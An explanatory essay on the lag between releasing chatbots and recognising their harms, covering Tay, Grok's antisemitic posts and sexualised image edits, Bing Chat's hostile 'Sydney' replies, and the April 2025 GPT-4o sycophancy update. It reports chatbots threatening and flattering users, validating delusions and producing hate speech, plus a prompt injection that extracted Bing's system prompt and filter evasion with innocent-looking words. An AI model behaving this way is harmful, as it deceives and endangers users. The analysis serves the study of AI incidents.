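# How Long It Took to Recognise Harms from Released Chatbots

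## What counts as a lag, and how to date one

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Most chatbots run on a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict which words come next. OpenAI released ChatGPT, the best-known chatbot, in November 2022. People use chatbots to write, look things up and ask for advice, and some use them for company.

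Chatbots have published racist posts, threatened users, flattered them absurdly and agreed with their delusions, and families have sued over suicides they blame on chatbots. In a few cases the public knew within hours of the release, but in others the developer took years to publicly acknowledge the problem. These delays are hard to compare because developers release the same chatbot repeatedly, and different people discover the same harm at different times.

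### How a chatbot changes after release

A chatbot keeps its name while its developer replaces the model behind it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this. Engineers start from a model that has already learned to predict text, and train it further on examples of ideal answers written by people or by existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a prompt, reward signals score its answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals reflect such things as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. Their relative weight shapes the chatbot's behaviour, so a new mixture can alter its manner in ways that nobody intended. Users may hear little about an update. OpenAI admitted that it had not announced one in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

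Before releasing a new version to everyone, OpenAI runs an A/B test, giving the candidate version to a small number of users and comparing their behaviour with that of the rest. It looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two side-by-side answers people prefer, and patterns of use. These signals roughly measure whether people like the model, so they are poor at detecting sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter, agree with or validate the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest. People often enjoy agreement, and OpenAI conceded that user feedback can favour the more agreeable answer.

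If a new version turns out badly, the developer can restore the previous version (a rollback). In April 2025 this took OpenAI about 24 hours. Editing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation, is faster but only a partial repair. Repair can therefore be quick when an earlier version without the fault exists, so if such a harm lasts for months, most of that time was spent noticing it or deciding to act.

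### Releasing in order to learn

Iterative deployment is the policy of releasing AI systems in steps, so that the developer can fix problems found in use before releasing stronger systems. OpenAI, its best-known advocate, recommended "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration" in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from early 2023. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the company's term for systems generally smarter than people. On the way to AGI, society would learn from weaker systems while the stakes were still fairly low.

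OpenAI put the case more practically that April in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), writing that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". It would therefore release systems gradually, to a widening group of people, and improve them as it went. By 2025 it was making a stronger claim, writing in *How we think about safety and alignment* that the way to make the next system safe is to "learn from the current system", and that deployment "aids rather than opposes safety". Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, objected that the statement tilted the company towards releasing models unless the evidence of immediate danger was incontrovertible (Fortune, 2025). The policy of gradual release still stands. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "one of the most important things we've figured out" in *Our principles* (2026), though he added that it was not the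 company's only safety strategy.

All of this depends on somebody noticing the harm in time. OpenAI issued five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after it entered ChatGPT in May 2024. At that pace, a harm noticed within three days would affect one version, while a harm noticed after two years would affect about ten. In the slower case, the company would still have learned a good deal from the system in use, but it would have missed the harm. Some harms are also slow to develop. According to *LLM Harms* (2025), wrong medical advice can do damage within seconds, while other harms build up over months or years. Developers cannot detect those slower harms quickly, however hard they look.

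### The dates

Release is the date a chatbot, or a new version of its model, became available to the public. First harm is the date someone first suffered from it. The first warning is the first dated report, from inside or outside the company, of the behaviour or the harm in actual use. The developer's awareness begins on the date someone at the company first knew of the problem. Acknowledgement is the date the developer publicly said the problem existed. The remedy is the date a change meant to stop the harm reached users. The recognition lag is the time from release to acknowledgement, unless another pair of dates is given beside it.

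The order can vary. A user may report an alarming answer before it has hurt anyone, and a company may release a fix without acknowledging a problem.

Medicine offers a precedent for keeping these dates separate. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, measured three intervals for each drug they could date. For drugs launched after 1960, the median time was four years from launch to the first published report of an adverse reaction, three years from that report to the first withdrawal, and ten years from launch to withdrawal. (The first two medians need not add up to the third.) Drugs whose adverse reactions were reported sooner after launch were not withdrawn correspondingly sooner after the report. A single figure for the whole period would not show whether the delay was in noticing the harm or in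 acting on it.

The same review is a useful model for choosing dates, because the reviewers moved a date back whenever they found an earlier report of the reaction. A first warning is only the first one known, so later research can move its date earlier but not later. The measured time from release to first warning is therefore a maximum, and the measured time from first warning to acknowledgement is a minimum.

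A forecast is a published prediction that a harm could occur, made before anyone knew of a case. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) draws the underlying distinction between risk, which is the probability of a setback, and harm, which is a setback that has happened to someone. A doctor who writes that people may one day stop their medicine on a chatbot's advice has made a forecast, while one who treats such a patient and reports the case has given a warning. Forecasts bear on whether a developer could have foreseen a harm, but they are a bad starting point for measuring a lag because many turn out to be wrong. For example, OpenAI once held back the weights of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of what people would do with them, and Altman now describes that worry as misplaced.

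The date of the first harm is the hardest to establish. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as unsolved when a single AI incident begins and ends, and whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. Harm from a chatbot may also grow over weeks of conversation, with no single message marking the start.

### Three days or two years

An invented case shows how much the choice of dates matters. A company releases a chatbot called Pip on 3 March 2023. From the start, Pip tends to approve when users say they have stopped taking a prescribed medicine. On 10 June 2023 a man who stopped his heart tablets with Pip's encouragement goes into hospital. His daughter writes to the company on 14 August, and a support agent files the message. The company updates the model several times, and the version it releases on 28 February 2025 is far more effusive.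 Users post screenshots, and on 3 March 2025 the company says publicly that Pip agrees too readily.

| Counted from | Counted to | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Release of the latest version | Acknowledgement | 3 days |
| Release of the product | Acknowledgement | 2 years |
| First harm | Acknowledgement | almost 21 months |
| First warning | Acknowledgement | about 18 months |
| Release of the product | First warning | just over 5 months |

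Every figure in the table is correct, but the three days apply to the February version, and the man in hospital had been using an earlier one. The lag should therefore run from the release of the new version if an update introduced the behaviour, and from the release of the product if the behaviour was there from the start. Outsiders often cannot tell which it was, and in that case it is best to give both figures.

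The remedy raises a similar problem. Suppose the company rolls Pip back to the previous version on 4 March. The rollback counts as a remedy because the company meant it to stop the harm and it reached users. But the previous version also gave approving, though less enthusiastic, replies to people giving up their medicine.

### What the public record can date

Company posts are the best source for the dates of release, acknowledgement and remedy, and usually give the exact day, but they need careful reading. Near the top of its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI gave the release date as 25 April 2025, but further down it explained that the rollout had started on 24 April and finished on the 25th. That one-day difference is considerable for a lag of three days, though trivial for one of years. Companies are vaguer about when they became aware of a problem. In the same post, OpenAI wrote that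 its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", without giving a date.

Regulation does not yet fill the gap. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act requires serious incidents to be reported within ten days for a death, two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and 15 days otherwise. But Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whose Risks Count?* that this duty falls on providers of high-risk systems, and the reports go to the authorities, not the public.

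Press reports show when a journalist learned of a harm. The main public databases of AI incidents rely largely on these reports, so they have the same delay. Allmendinger and colleagues collected 9,001 incidents of all kinds, not only those involving chatbots, and found the date the harm began for 4,276, fewer than half. Where they had both dates, the database's date was a median of 117 days after the harm began, and the middle half of cases ranged from 5 to 485 days. Some start dates are approximate, because when the researchers knew only the month or year, they used its first day. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a mean reporting delay of 170 days for self-driving cars.

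The databases also miss many cases. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs one of them, and its guide, *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, says that publicly reported cases are probably only a subset of the total. Rising counts don't show when a harm became common, either. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports a search of the OECD monitor for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or suicidal thoughts, or failed to discourage them. The search found eight cases for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Chatbots may have done more harm in 2025, more people may have been using them, or reporters may have started looking for such cases. Abraham and colleagues warn that raw counts cannot distinguish between these explanations, and that a harm with no recorded cases may have gone unnoticed.

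Users' own posts often come earlier, and they are time-stamped. Rowe and colleagues used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts written between January 2025 and June 2026, and extracted 575,000 that seemed to describe harms or worries connected with AI. In a hand-checked sample, about three in ten of the extracted posts were wrongly included, and the researchers treat the rest as "noisy traces" rather than established facts. A post can still serve as a first warning if somebody later confirms what it describes.

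Clinicians write medical notes at the time, usually before any publicity or lawsuit could influence the account, so a note can show that a patient was ill, and talking about a chatbot, on a given day. It cannot show that the chatbot made the patient ill, and the illness may have begun long before the appointment. The clinician will mention the chatbot only if the patient or a relative does. Privacy rules also keep notes out of public view until researchers get permission to search them, which may be years later.

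Court filings often contain the most detailed chronology, sometimes with passages from the conversations, but most of them also need the most caution. A complaint, the document that opens a civil lawsuit, gives the plaintiff's version of events, which no court has tested when the press reports it. In the United States, a judge who refuses to dismiss a case early has generally assumed the alleged facts to be true for the sake of argument, without finding them true, and many suits end in a settlement with no findings. Incident databases do not remove the problem. The AI Incident Database, one of the largest, defines an incident as an "alleged" harm or near harm.

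A complaint establishes its own filing date. Once a developer receives it, the developer cannot plausibly say that nobody had told it of the alleged harm. The other dates in the complaint, such as when a user first mentioned suicide or when the company's staff supposedly knew, remain allegations until a court finds them proved or the company admits them. Whether the conversations caused a death is a separate question. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) mentions two reported suicides that followed weeks or months of intensive chatbot use, and cautions that the accounts do not establish causation.

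## Tay and Grok: harmful public posts noticed within hours

Harms were recognised fastest when chatbots posted on a social network, where strangers can read every reply. Microsoft's Tay was an early case. Two more involved Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, and the harm in the second took days to recognise and months to remedy.

### Tay, March 2016

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay on Twitter, a chatbot that imitated a young American and was meant to entertain people aged 18 to 24. Fortune (2016) reported that Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it, and described such chatbots as research projects that might never become products.

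Within hours, Tay was parroting racist messages and then producing its own, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Microsoft deactivated it in under 24 hours, the BBC reported in *Tay*. By then it had tweeted more than 96,000 times, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. That averages over 4,000 tweets an hour, far more than Microsoft's staff could have checked as they went out.

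On the Thursday a Microsoft spokesperson told eWeek that some users had made a coordinated effort to draw inappropriate replies from Tay. Microsoft therefore took about a day to recognise the harm, and no longer to remedy it. On the Friday Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, apologised in the company's *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016). He wrote that Microsoft had filtered Tay's output, run user studies with varied groups and stress-tested it before release. The company also had long experience with XiaoIce, a similar chatbot that some 40 million people were using in China. None of this had prepared Microsoft for the attack, which Lee said had exploited a vulnerability that he did not specify.

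Lee concluded that developers have to "iterate with many people and often in public forums", which is close to the argument OpenAI would make for iterative deployment seven years later. Tay partly supports this view. One day in public exposed a weakness that the tests and the Chinese release had missed, but it also meant a day of racist tweets. Microsoft could also act easily on what it learned, because Tay was an experiment and switching it off did the company little harm beyond embarrassment.

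### Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025

xAI released Grok in November 2023. On X, as Twitter is now called, a user can tag the @grok account in a conversation and receive a public reply. Musk owns X as well as xAI. On 8 July 2025 some of these replies praised Hitler, repeated an antisemitic meme about Jewish surnames and adopted the name "MechaHitler".

xAI explained itself late on Friday 11 July, in a statement that Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. The trouble started at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, when an update to the code behind @grok brought back a set of outdated instructions. Staff saw the bad replies the next morning and began investigating. xAI disabled @grok on X at about 3.13 pm, some 16 hours after the update. Since the staff had noticed the problem before noon, at least three of those hours passed after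 the company knew.

The acknowledgement came at about 4 pm Pacific time, when the Grok account posted that xAI was removing the inappropriate posts. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) gives the time, and *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) treated the post as a statement by the company. The recognition lag was about 17 hours. The same account had called the replies an "unacceptable error" an hour earlier, but that apology may have been another generated reply, since the account publishes the model's output as well as the company's announcements.

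To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, which remove parts of a system to see which ones produce the fault. It blamed three lines in the revived instructions. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, these lines together led Grok to prioritise engaging replies over its other values and to echo hate speech already in a thread. The company deleted the instructions, restructured the system, ran further tests and published the new system prompt.

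I would treat this account with caution. Musk announced an improved Grok on 4 July, and Czopek reports that over that holiday weekend xAI changed Grok's public instructions so that it would not shy away from politically incorrect claims. The Hitler posts followed within days. xAI blamed old code that came back on the 7th, but nobody outside the company could repeat its tests. In *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), sent that month and published by Senator Hickenlooper's office, members of Congress dated the update to 4 July. The lag from that date is four days. I don't expect the difference to matter much, since both figures are short, but the earlier date implies a deliberate change of tone that went too far, and the later one an accident in the code.

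The letter also raised an incident from May 2025, when Grok inserted remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies about baseball and taxes. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt and promised on 15 May that employees would no longer be able to alter the prompt without review. Less than eight weeks later, faulty instructions reached the public again. The members of Congress asked which checks xAI had put in place, and whether its tests before the May and July updates had shown any warning signs. A review of prompt changes might not have caught a change to the surrounding code. Still, xAI had recognised the May incident within about a day but had not learned enough from it to prevent the next one.

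### Why readers noticed so quickly

Anyone could see what was wrong with these posts without knowing who had asked the question, what had come earlier in the conversation or how the person was feeling. Publishing a tweet that praises Hitler is itself harmful, so there was no dispute about whether the chatbot had caused something that happened later. Outsiders can't recognise harm this way when a chatbot flatters one user in a private conversation.

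Readers could also complain on the same network where the posts appeared. Users took screenshots, which survived after xAI deleted the originals, and journalists could work from them without the company's help. In its post of 8 July, xAI credited X's users with helping it identify the problem quickly. Earlier, in February 2025, an employee had instructed Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, wrote that the company reversed this as soon as users pointed it out.

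That February case was harder to spot because an answer that leaves out Musk's name looks ordinary. Users found the instruction by asking Grok to show its "thought process", where it appeared in plain words. If xAI had hidden that part of the output, the omission might have lasted much longer.

### Sexualised images, winter 2025–26

In May 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that some X users were getting Grok to undress women in photographs. At the end of the year, large numbers of people used it to make these deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people) of women and children. The rest of this chronology comes from the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the findings of an investigation in which the regulator questioned both companies. PIPEDA is Canada's private-sector privacy law.

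| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About April 2025 | xAI lets users edit photographs by tagging @grok |
| 6 May 2025 | 404 Media reports that Grok will undress women in pictures on X |
| July 2025 | xAI introduces Grok Imagine, which keeps the original face more accurately |
| 23–24 December 2025 | xAI adds an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including other users' pictures |
| 28 December 2025 | X and xAI become aware of the sexualised images, by their own account, and X starts its crisis protocol |
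| 8 January 2026 | xAI blocks sexualised edits of real people through @grok, and limits image generation there to paying users |
| 14 January 2026 | xAI extends the block on sexualised edits to its other versions of Grok |
| 11 June 2026 | The Privacy Commissioner finds the matter unresolved |

The companies recognised the harm within four or five days of the button's release, but about eight months after the release of the editing feature. The first warning had appeared only about a month after that feature's release. 404 Media's report shows that the behaviour was public, dated and easy to check long before the button made it popular, though it doesn't prove that anyone at xAI had read the report. Public posts make it easy for outsiders to notice a harm, but the developer may not respond until the outcry is much larger.

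The date of acknowledgement is uncertain for the same reason as in July. On 28 December the @grok account apologised for a sexualised image of two girls who looked between 12 and 16. A few days later it posted that "we've identified lapses in safeguards", the German broadcaster DW reported. If these posts count as company statements, xAI acknowledged the problem within five days of the button's launch. The X Safety team's announcement of 14 January, three weeks after the launch, is clearly a company statement.

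On 2 January Reuters watched requests to Grok for ten minutes and counted 102 attempts to put people in bikinis, according to DW. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok generated about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, more than 23,000 of them of children. The Commissioner took no position on the exact number. The period begins the day after the companies say they became aware of the problem and ends on the day of the first restriction, so by their account all of these images were generated after they knew.

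X and xAI blamed "adversarial users" who got round the safeguards with innocent-looking words such as "paint" or "floss". That may explain why the filters failed at first, but it hardly explains the next eleven days. xAI had switched @grok off within hours in July, and the January limit on unpaid accounts was also a simple step. The company seems to have been less willing to switch off image editing, because it was promoting the feature and had no earlier version that was clearly safe. The July fault lay in a few lines of instructions that nobody wanted to keep.

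The restrictions worked only in part. Nolan (2026) reported on 9 January that image generation was now limited to subscribers, so paying users could still use it. On 14 January, xAI extended its block on sexualised edits to the separate Grok app and website, and X announced that Grok would no longer undress real people for any user, including subscribers. The Washington Times (2026) noted a day later that, according to multiple reports, Grok was still doing so.

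There was some improvement. AI Forensics, a research group, found people in minimal clothing in over half of the 20,000 Grok images it analysed from the last week of December, and in close to a tenth of its sample from 13 and 14 January. X told the Commissioner in March that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations" by about half. It did not give the original total, so nobody can work out how many images remained. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported on an investigation that had found such images still on the Grok platform. Hosting old images is a different failure from making new ones, though the difference may matter little to the people pictured.

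Neither company had rated the danger highly in advance. In its internal privacy assessment, xAI noted that someone could use the model to make photorealistic images for sexual exploitation. It rated the occasional generation of sexualised deepfakes a "low" risk, given the existing safeguards, and did not consider what would happen if large numbers of users tried at once. xAI also did not assess @grok separately, arguing that the account was just another way to use the same service. The Commissioner disagreed, because @grok posts its pictures where everyone in the thread can see them.

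That difference between the public account and the private app also affected what anyone could count. X told the Commissioner that it had removed 126 posts after reports from users in Canada. When asked for a comparable figure for the separate app and website, where other people see an image only if the user shares a link, xAI said it had no reliable way to produce one. Images made there could have been as bad or worse, and there were no bystanders to report them.

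The Commissioner judged the companies' response "insufficient and untimely" and recommended that they suspend Grok Imagine until they could show that their safeguards worked. The companies replied that suspension was not warranted, described further filters and promised quarterly reports. The Commissioner accepted that the new safeguards might reduce the risk, but found that the companies had not shown that they did.

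RTTNews reported that Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and demanded an explanation by 9 January. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. By 14 October, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), Ofcom had narrowed the case to X's duties concerning illegal content and was still gathering evidence. It had not issued a provisional finding.

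The European Union's Digital Services Act, which already required the largest platforms to assess the risks of their services every year, might have caught the problem before release. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three reports mentioned Grok, although the chatbot was built into the network. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (European Commission, 2026) announced that the EU's institutions had agreed in May 2026 to ban "nudification" apps. The ban took effect in the first week of December. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new rule more than it needed to enforce the existing law. The Commission's investigation of X was still open when the ban took effect, more than eleven months after the button appeared.

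## Bing Chat: days after launch, but months after the first complaint

Bing Chat's hostile replies appeared in private conversations, and enough users published theirs that Microsoft acknowledged the problem within nine days of the launch. But a tester in India had described the same behaviour on Microsoft's support forum almost eleven weeks before the launch.

### February 2023, day by day

On Tuesday 7 February 2023, Microsoft (2023) announced a new version of its Bing search engine, with a chatbot that could search the web and summarise what it found. The chatbot ran on a model from OpenAI. Microsoft was OpenAI's closest partner and had invested billions of dollars in it. Microsoft deployed the chatbot iteratively. It opened a limited preview with a waiting list, planned to extend it to millions of people within weeks, and wanted "critical feedback" from real use to improve its models.

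Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, wrote that week that Bing had replaced Google as his favourite search engine. On 10 February Benj Edwards reported in Ars Technica on a prompt injection attack, in which a user types text that overrides a chatbot's instructions. The attack got Bing to reveal its system prompt, including the code name Sydney.

The hostility came to light the following week, when people on the waiting list began to get access. On 14 February, according to the programmer Simon Willison's timeline in *Notes from Bing Chat* (2024), Edwards described how Bing "loses its mind" when a user gives it an Ars Technica article. At about the same time Marvin von Hagen, who had posted the hidden instructions on Twitter, asked Bing what it thought of him. Bing found his tweet through a web search and replied that its rules were more important than not harming him.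 On 15 February Willison collected the strangest examples in *Bing* (2023), whose full title quotes another reply, "I will not harm you unless you harm me first".

Microsoft responded on 15 or 16 February with *The new Bing & Edge*, a post on the preview's first week. Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft* (2023) covered it at 7.41 on the morning of the 16th. Microsoft began by reporting that 71% of users had given the AI-powered answers a thumbs up. Further down, it admitted that in chats of 15 or more questions Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies outside "our designed tone".

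Microsoft said that a very long chat could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the tone of the user's messages. Both explanations are plausible, because a language model bases each reply on the conversation so far, and a quarrel makes another quarrelsome reply more likely. Microsoft added that this took a lot of prompting and that most users would never see it. The wording was mild, given that the chatbot had been threatening people, but it counts as the acknowledgement.

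Also on 16 February, the Times published the best-known report, Roose (2023), *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*. Over two hours, the chatbot had told Roose that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine, that it loved him and that he was not happily married. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab".

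### The cap on conversation length

On Friday 17 February, ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited Bing Chat to five turns a session and 50 a day (OnMSFT, *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session*, 2023). A turn was one question and its answer. After five turns, the user had to start a new topic, which cleared the earlier conversation so that it could no longer influence the replies. Bing also began to decline questions about its feelings or about Sydney, with a stock reply that it preferred not to continue the conversation.

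The cap prevented the long conversations in which the fault appeared, without changing the model. Microsoft could do this quickly because it didn't have to retrain anything or find an earlier version to restore. The limit of five turns was also well below the 15 questions at which Microsoft had said the trouble began.

In its announcement of the cap, also headed *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft said that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Even 1% of a million conversations is 10,000 very long ones, and Microsoft was preparing for millions of users.

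Some of those users liked the long conversations, and the cap caused a backlash on social media. Microsoft loosened it almost at once, on 21 February according to OnMSFT (2023). Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* reported that the new limits were six turns a session and 60 a day, and that the company wanted to bring longer chats back responsibly. Microsoft also began testing a setting that let users choose between precise and more creative answers. By 1 June, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*, the limits were 30 turns a session and 300 a day.

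Thirty turns is twice the length at which Microsoft had first reported trouble, so raising the limit was safe only if Microsoft's changes to the model had worked. The higher limit is not itself evidence that they had. Conversation length would matter again with ChatGPT, as OpenAI later admitted that the chatbot's safeguards could weaken in long conversations.

### The complaint of 23 November 2022

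On Monday 20 February, three days after the cap, Ben Schmidt of the data-mapping company Nomic drew attention on Mastodon to an old thread on Microsoft's support forum. Deepa Gupta, a user in India, had started it on 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Mollman (2023) retold the exchange for Fortune in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*. Gupta wrote that a Microsoft chatbot named Sydney "became rude" after a comparison with a robot called Sofia. When Gupta proposed to report it, the chatbot replied that nobody would listen and that Gupta was "irrelevant and doomed". *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (Willison, 2023) quoted another reply, which included "I do not need or want your feedback".

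Al-Sibai, in *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago*, described a later exchange in the thread, dated 5 December, in which the chatbot insisted that Parag Agrawal still ran Twitter. When the user objected that Elon Musk now owned the company, the chatbot accused the user of spreading disinformation. In February, users of the new Bing had a similar argument with it about whether the year was still 2022.

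Neither Fortune nor Futurism, which published Al-Sibai's article, could verify the transcripts. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus writes in *What did they know, and when did they know it?* that he first suspected a hoax but changed his mind after tracing the thread to Microsoft's website. The thread's date is the best argument that it is real, because in November 2022 there was no famous Sydney for a hoaxer to imitate. Microsoft also confirmed that it had tested a chatbot of that name in India. The forum is now gone, so the thread can only be checked in an archived copy.

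### Microsoft's reply about older models

Caitlin Roulston, Microsoft's director of communications, told The Verge that Sydney was "an old codename for a chat feature based on earlier models". She said Microsoft had begun testing it in India in late 2020 and that the lessons from those tests had helped with the new Bing. MobileSyrup's *Microsoft has reportedly been testing its Bing AI chatbot “for years”* (2023) reprinted her statement, along with The Verge's finding that public tests began in a few countries in 2021.

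The reply is fair for the early years. Windows Central's *New Bing's 'Sydney' personality was secretly in testing for years by Microsoft* reported that the company started exploring how to put OpenAI's technology into Bing only after OpenAI showed it a new model in the summer of 2022. The chatbot that people in India were talking to in 2020 or 2021 was probably very different from the one that declared its love for Roose.

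It is less convincing for November 2022. Microsoft confirmed in March 2023 that the new Bing had run on an early version of GPT-4, OpenAI's next large model, since its launch (Fortune, 2023). In June 2024, Roose (2024) reported an allegation by Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI. Kokotajlo said that in 2022 Microsoft had quietly tested a version of Bing in India that some OpenAI employees believed contained the unreleased GPT-4. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, denied that the Indian tests had used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, he corrected himself and said that Bing had run "a small flight" (a limited trial with real users) in which some results came from an early form of GPT-4. The correction came more than 18 months after Gupta's complaint.

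Gupta may have been talking to an older model. Shaw gave no dates for the test, and if it only mixed in results from the early GPT-4, other replies presumably came from elsewhere. The resemblance between the November and February replies is easier to explain if the same model produced both, but that is an inference. Even if the model was older, that is a weak excuse for missing the complaint. Microsoft said it had used the Indian tests to improve the new Bing, and a user's report of abusive replies was the kind of problem such tests are meant to find.

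### Nine days, twelve weeks or two years

| Counted from | Counted to | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Launch of the new Bing, 7 February 2023 | Acknowledgement, 15 or 16 February | 8 or 9 days |
| Launch of the new Bing | Cap on chats, 17 February | 10 days |
| Gupta's complaint, 23 November 2022 | Launch of the new Bing | 76 days |
| Gupta's complaint | Acknowledgement | 84 or 85 days |
| Gupta's complaint | Cap on chats | 86 days |
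| Start of the Indian tests, late 2020 | Acknowledgement | more than 2 years |

Nine days is a fair measure of how fast Microsoft reacted once large numbers of people were using the new version. It may even make Microsoft look slightly slower than it was, because most people on the waiting list got access only in the second week. Two years is an unfair measure, because nobody has shown a hostile reply from 2020 or 2021. A comment under Marcus's post links to a 2021 forum thread about a Bing chatbot named Sydney, but the link alone shows only that users had come across the chatbot by then.

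Microsoft had the information for at least twelve weeks before it acknowledged the problem, counting from Gupta's complaint, and someone may have complained earlier. Gupta's complaint is a dated report on the company's own website, and a Microsoft support agent replied to it. The slower cases also have a gap between a warning and the company's response.

If the early GPT-4 wrote the replies Gupta received, the Indian test was arguably the real release of that version, and the recognition lag should be counted from then. The starting date would fall between the summer of 2022 and 23 November, making the lag between twelve weeks and about eight months.

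### Why nobody acted on the complaint

The support agent who answered the thread did not know what it was about and asked whether it was "a Bing issue", according to *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’* (Matsakis, 2023). The confusion is understandable because Microsoft had not announced the chatbot. Another user on the forum wrote that the bot should be fixed completely or removed.

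Outsiders missed the thread for a similar reason. It was public from the day it went up, but few people knew that Microsoft had such a chatbot, so a stranger's quarrel with it was not news. Readers needed no such background to see what was wrong with a Hitler-praising post on X. Schmidt pointed out the thread 89 days after Gupta posted it, when the technology press was writing about Sydney.

The product's managers seem not to have known either. On Sunday 19 February Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, tweeted that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback" of this kind. He later conceded that his team's analysis seemed to have missed some complaints. His admission leaves unclear whether the analysis excluded Gupta's thread or included it but failed to pick it out.

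Other evidence suggests that some people did know. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board, with processes dating from 2021, to review powerful new models before their first release. Shaw conceded that the board had not reviewed the Indian test beforehand, though it gave approval later. According to Kokotajlo, the board learned of the test from a series of reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop the wider launch. If he is right, people with the authority to delay the launch had been warned. But his account is at least partly second-hand, and Shaw's quoted correction covers only the model and the missing review, not the reports of strange behaviour.

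According to Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat's unhinged responses*, the Wall Street Journal reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about "inaccurate or bizarre" replies if it put the early model into Bing. The summary doesn't make clear whether the warning rested on OpenAI's own trials of the model, which would make it a forecast, or came from the users in India, which would make it a second early report. Information about the test also spread poorly within OpenAI. According to Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*, the Journal later reported that an independent director learned of the test from an employee after a board meeting that Altman had attended without mentioning it.

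Microsoft had run a small trial with real users, as iterative deployment recommends, and at least one of them had reported the fault in writing. It could therefore have learned of the behaviour before launch even if Scott was right that nobody could have discovered it in the lab. When Fortune asked about Gupta's exchange, Microsoft did not comment on it and pointed to a blog post about the new Bing. It has not said publicly whether anyone passed the thread on to the Bing team, how many similar complaints the testers made, or whether anyone weighed them before 7 February.

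## The April 2025 GPT-4o update: withdrawn within days

In April 2025 ChatGPT drew complaints for being overly flattering and agreeable after an update to GPT-4o, and OpenAI withdrew the update within five days of starting to release it. Tay, Grok and Bing Chat, by contrast, alarmed people by being offensive or hostile.

### From Thursday to Tuesday

The new version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, began reaching users on Thursday 24 April and had reached all of them by Friday. In the release note, which BGR reprinted, OpenAI promised "subtle changes to the way it responds" that would make the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations.

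Users found the changes obvious. When one told ChatGPT about feeling like both "god" and a "prophet", it answered "That's incredibly powerful" (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality*). When another mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it replied that the idea "has potential" (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, New York Times).

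OpenAI's staff monitored early use and feedback over the weekend. By Sunday 27 April they could see that the model was not behaving as they wanted, and late that night they changed the system prompt to limit the damage. Altman acknowledged the problem on X the same day, writing that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the chatbot's personality "too sycophant-y and annoying" and promising fixes, "some today and some this week".

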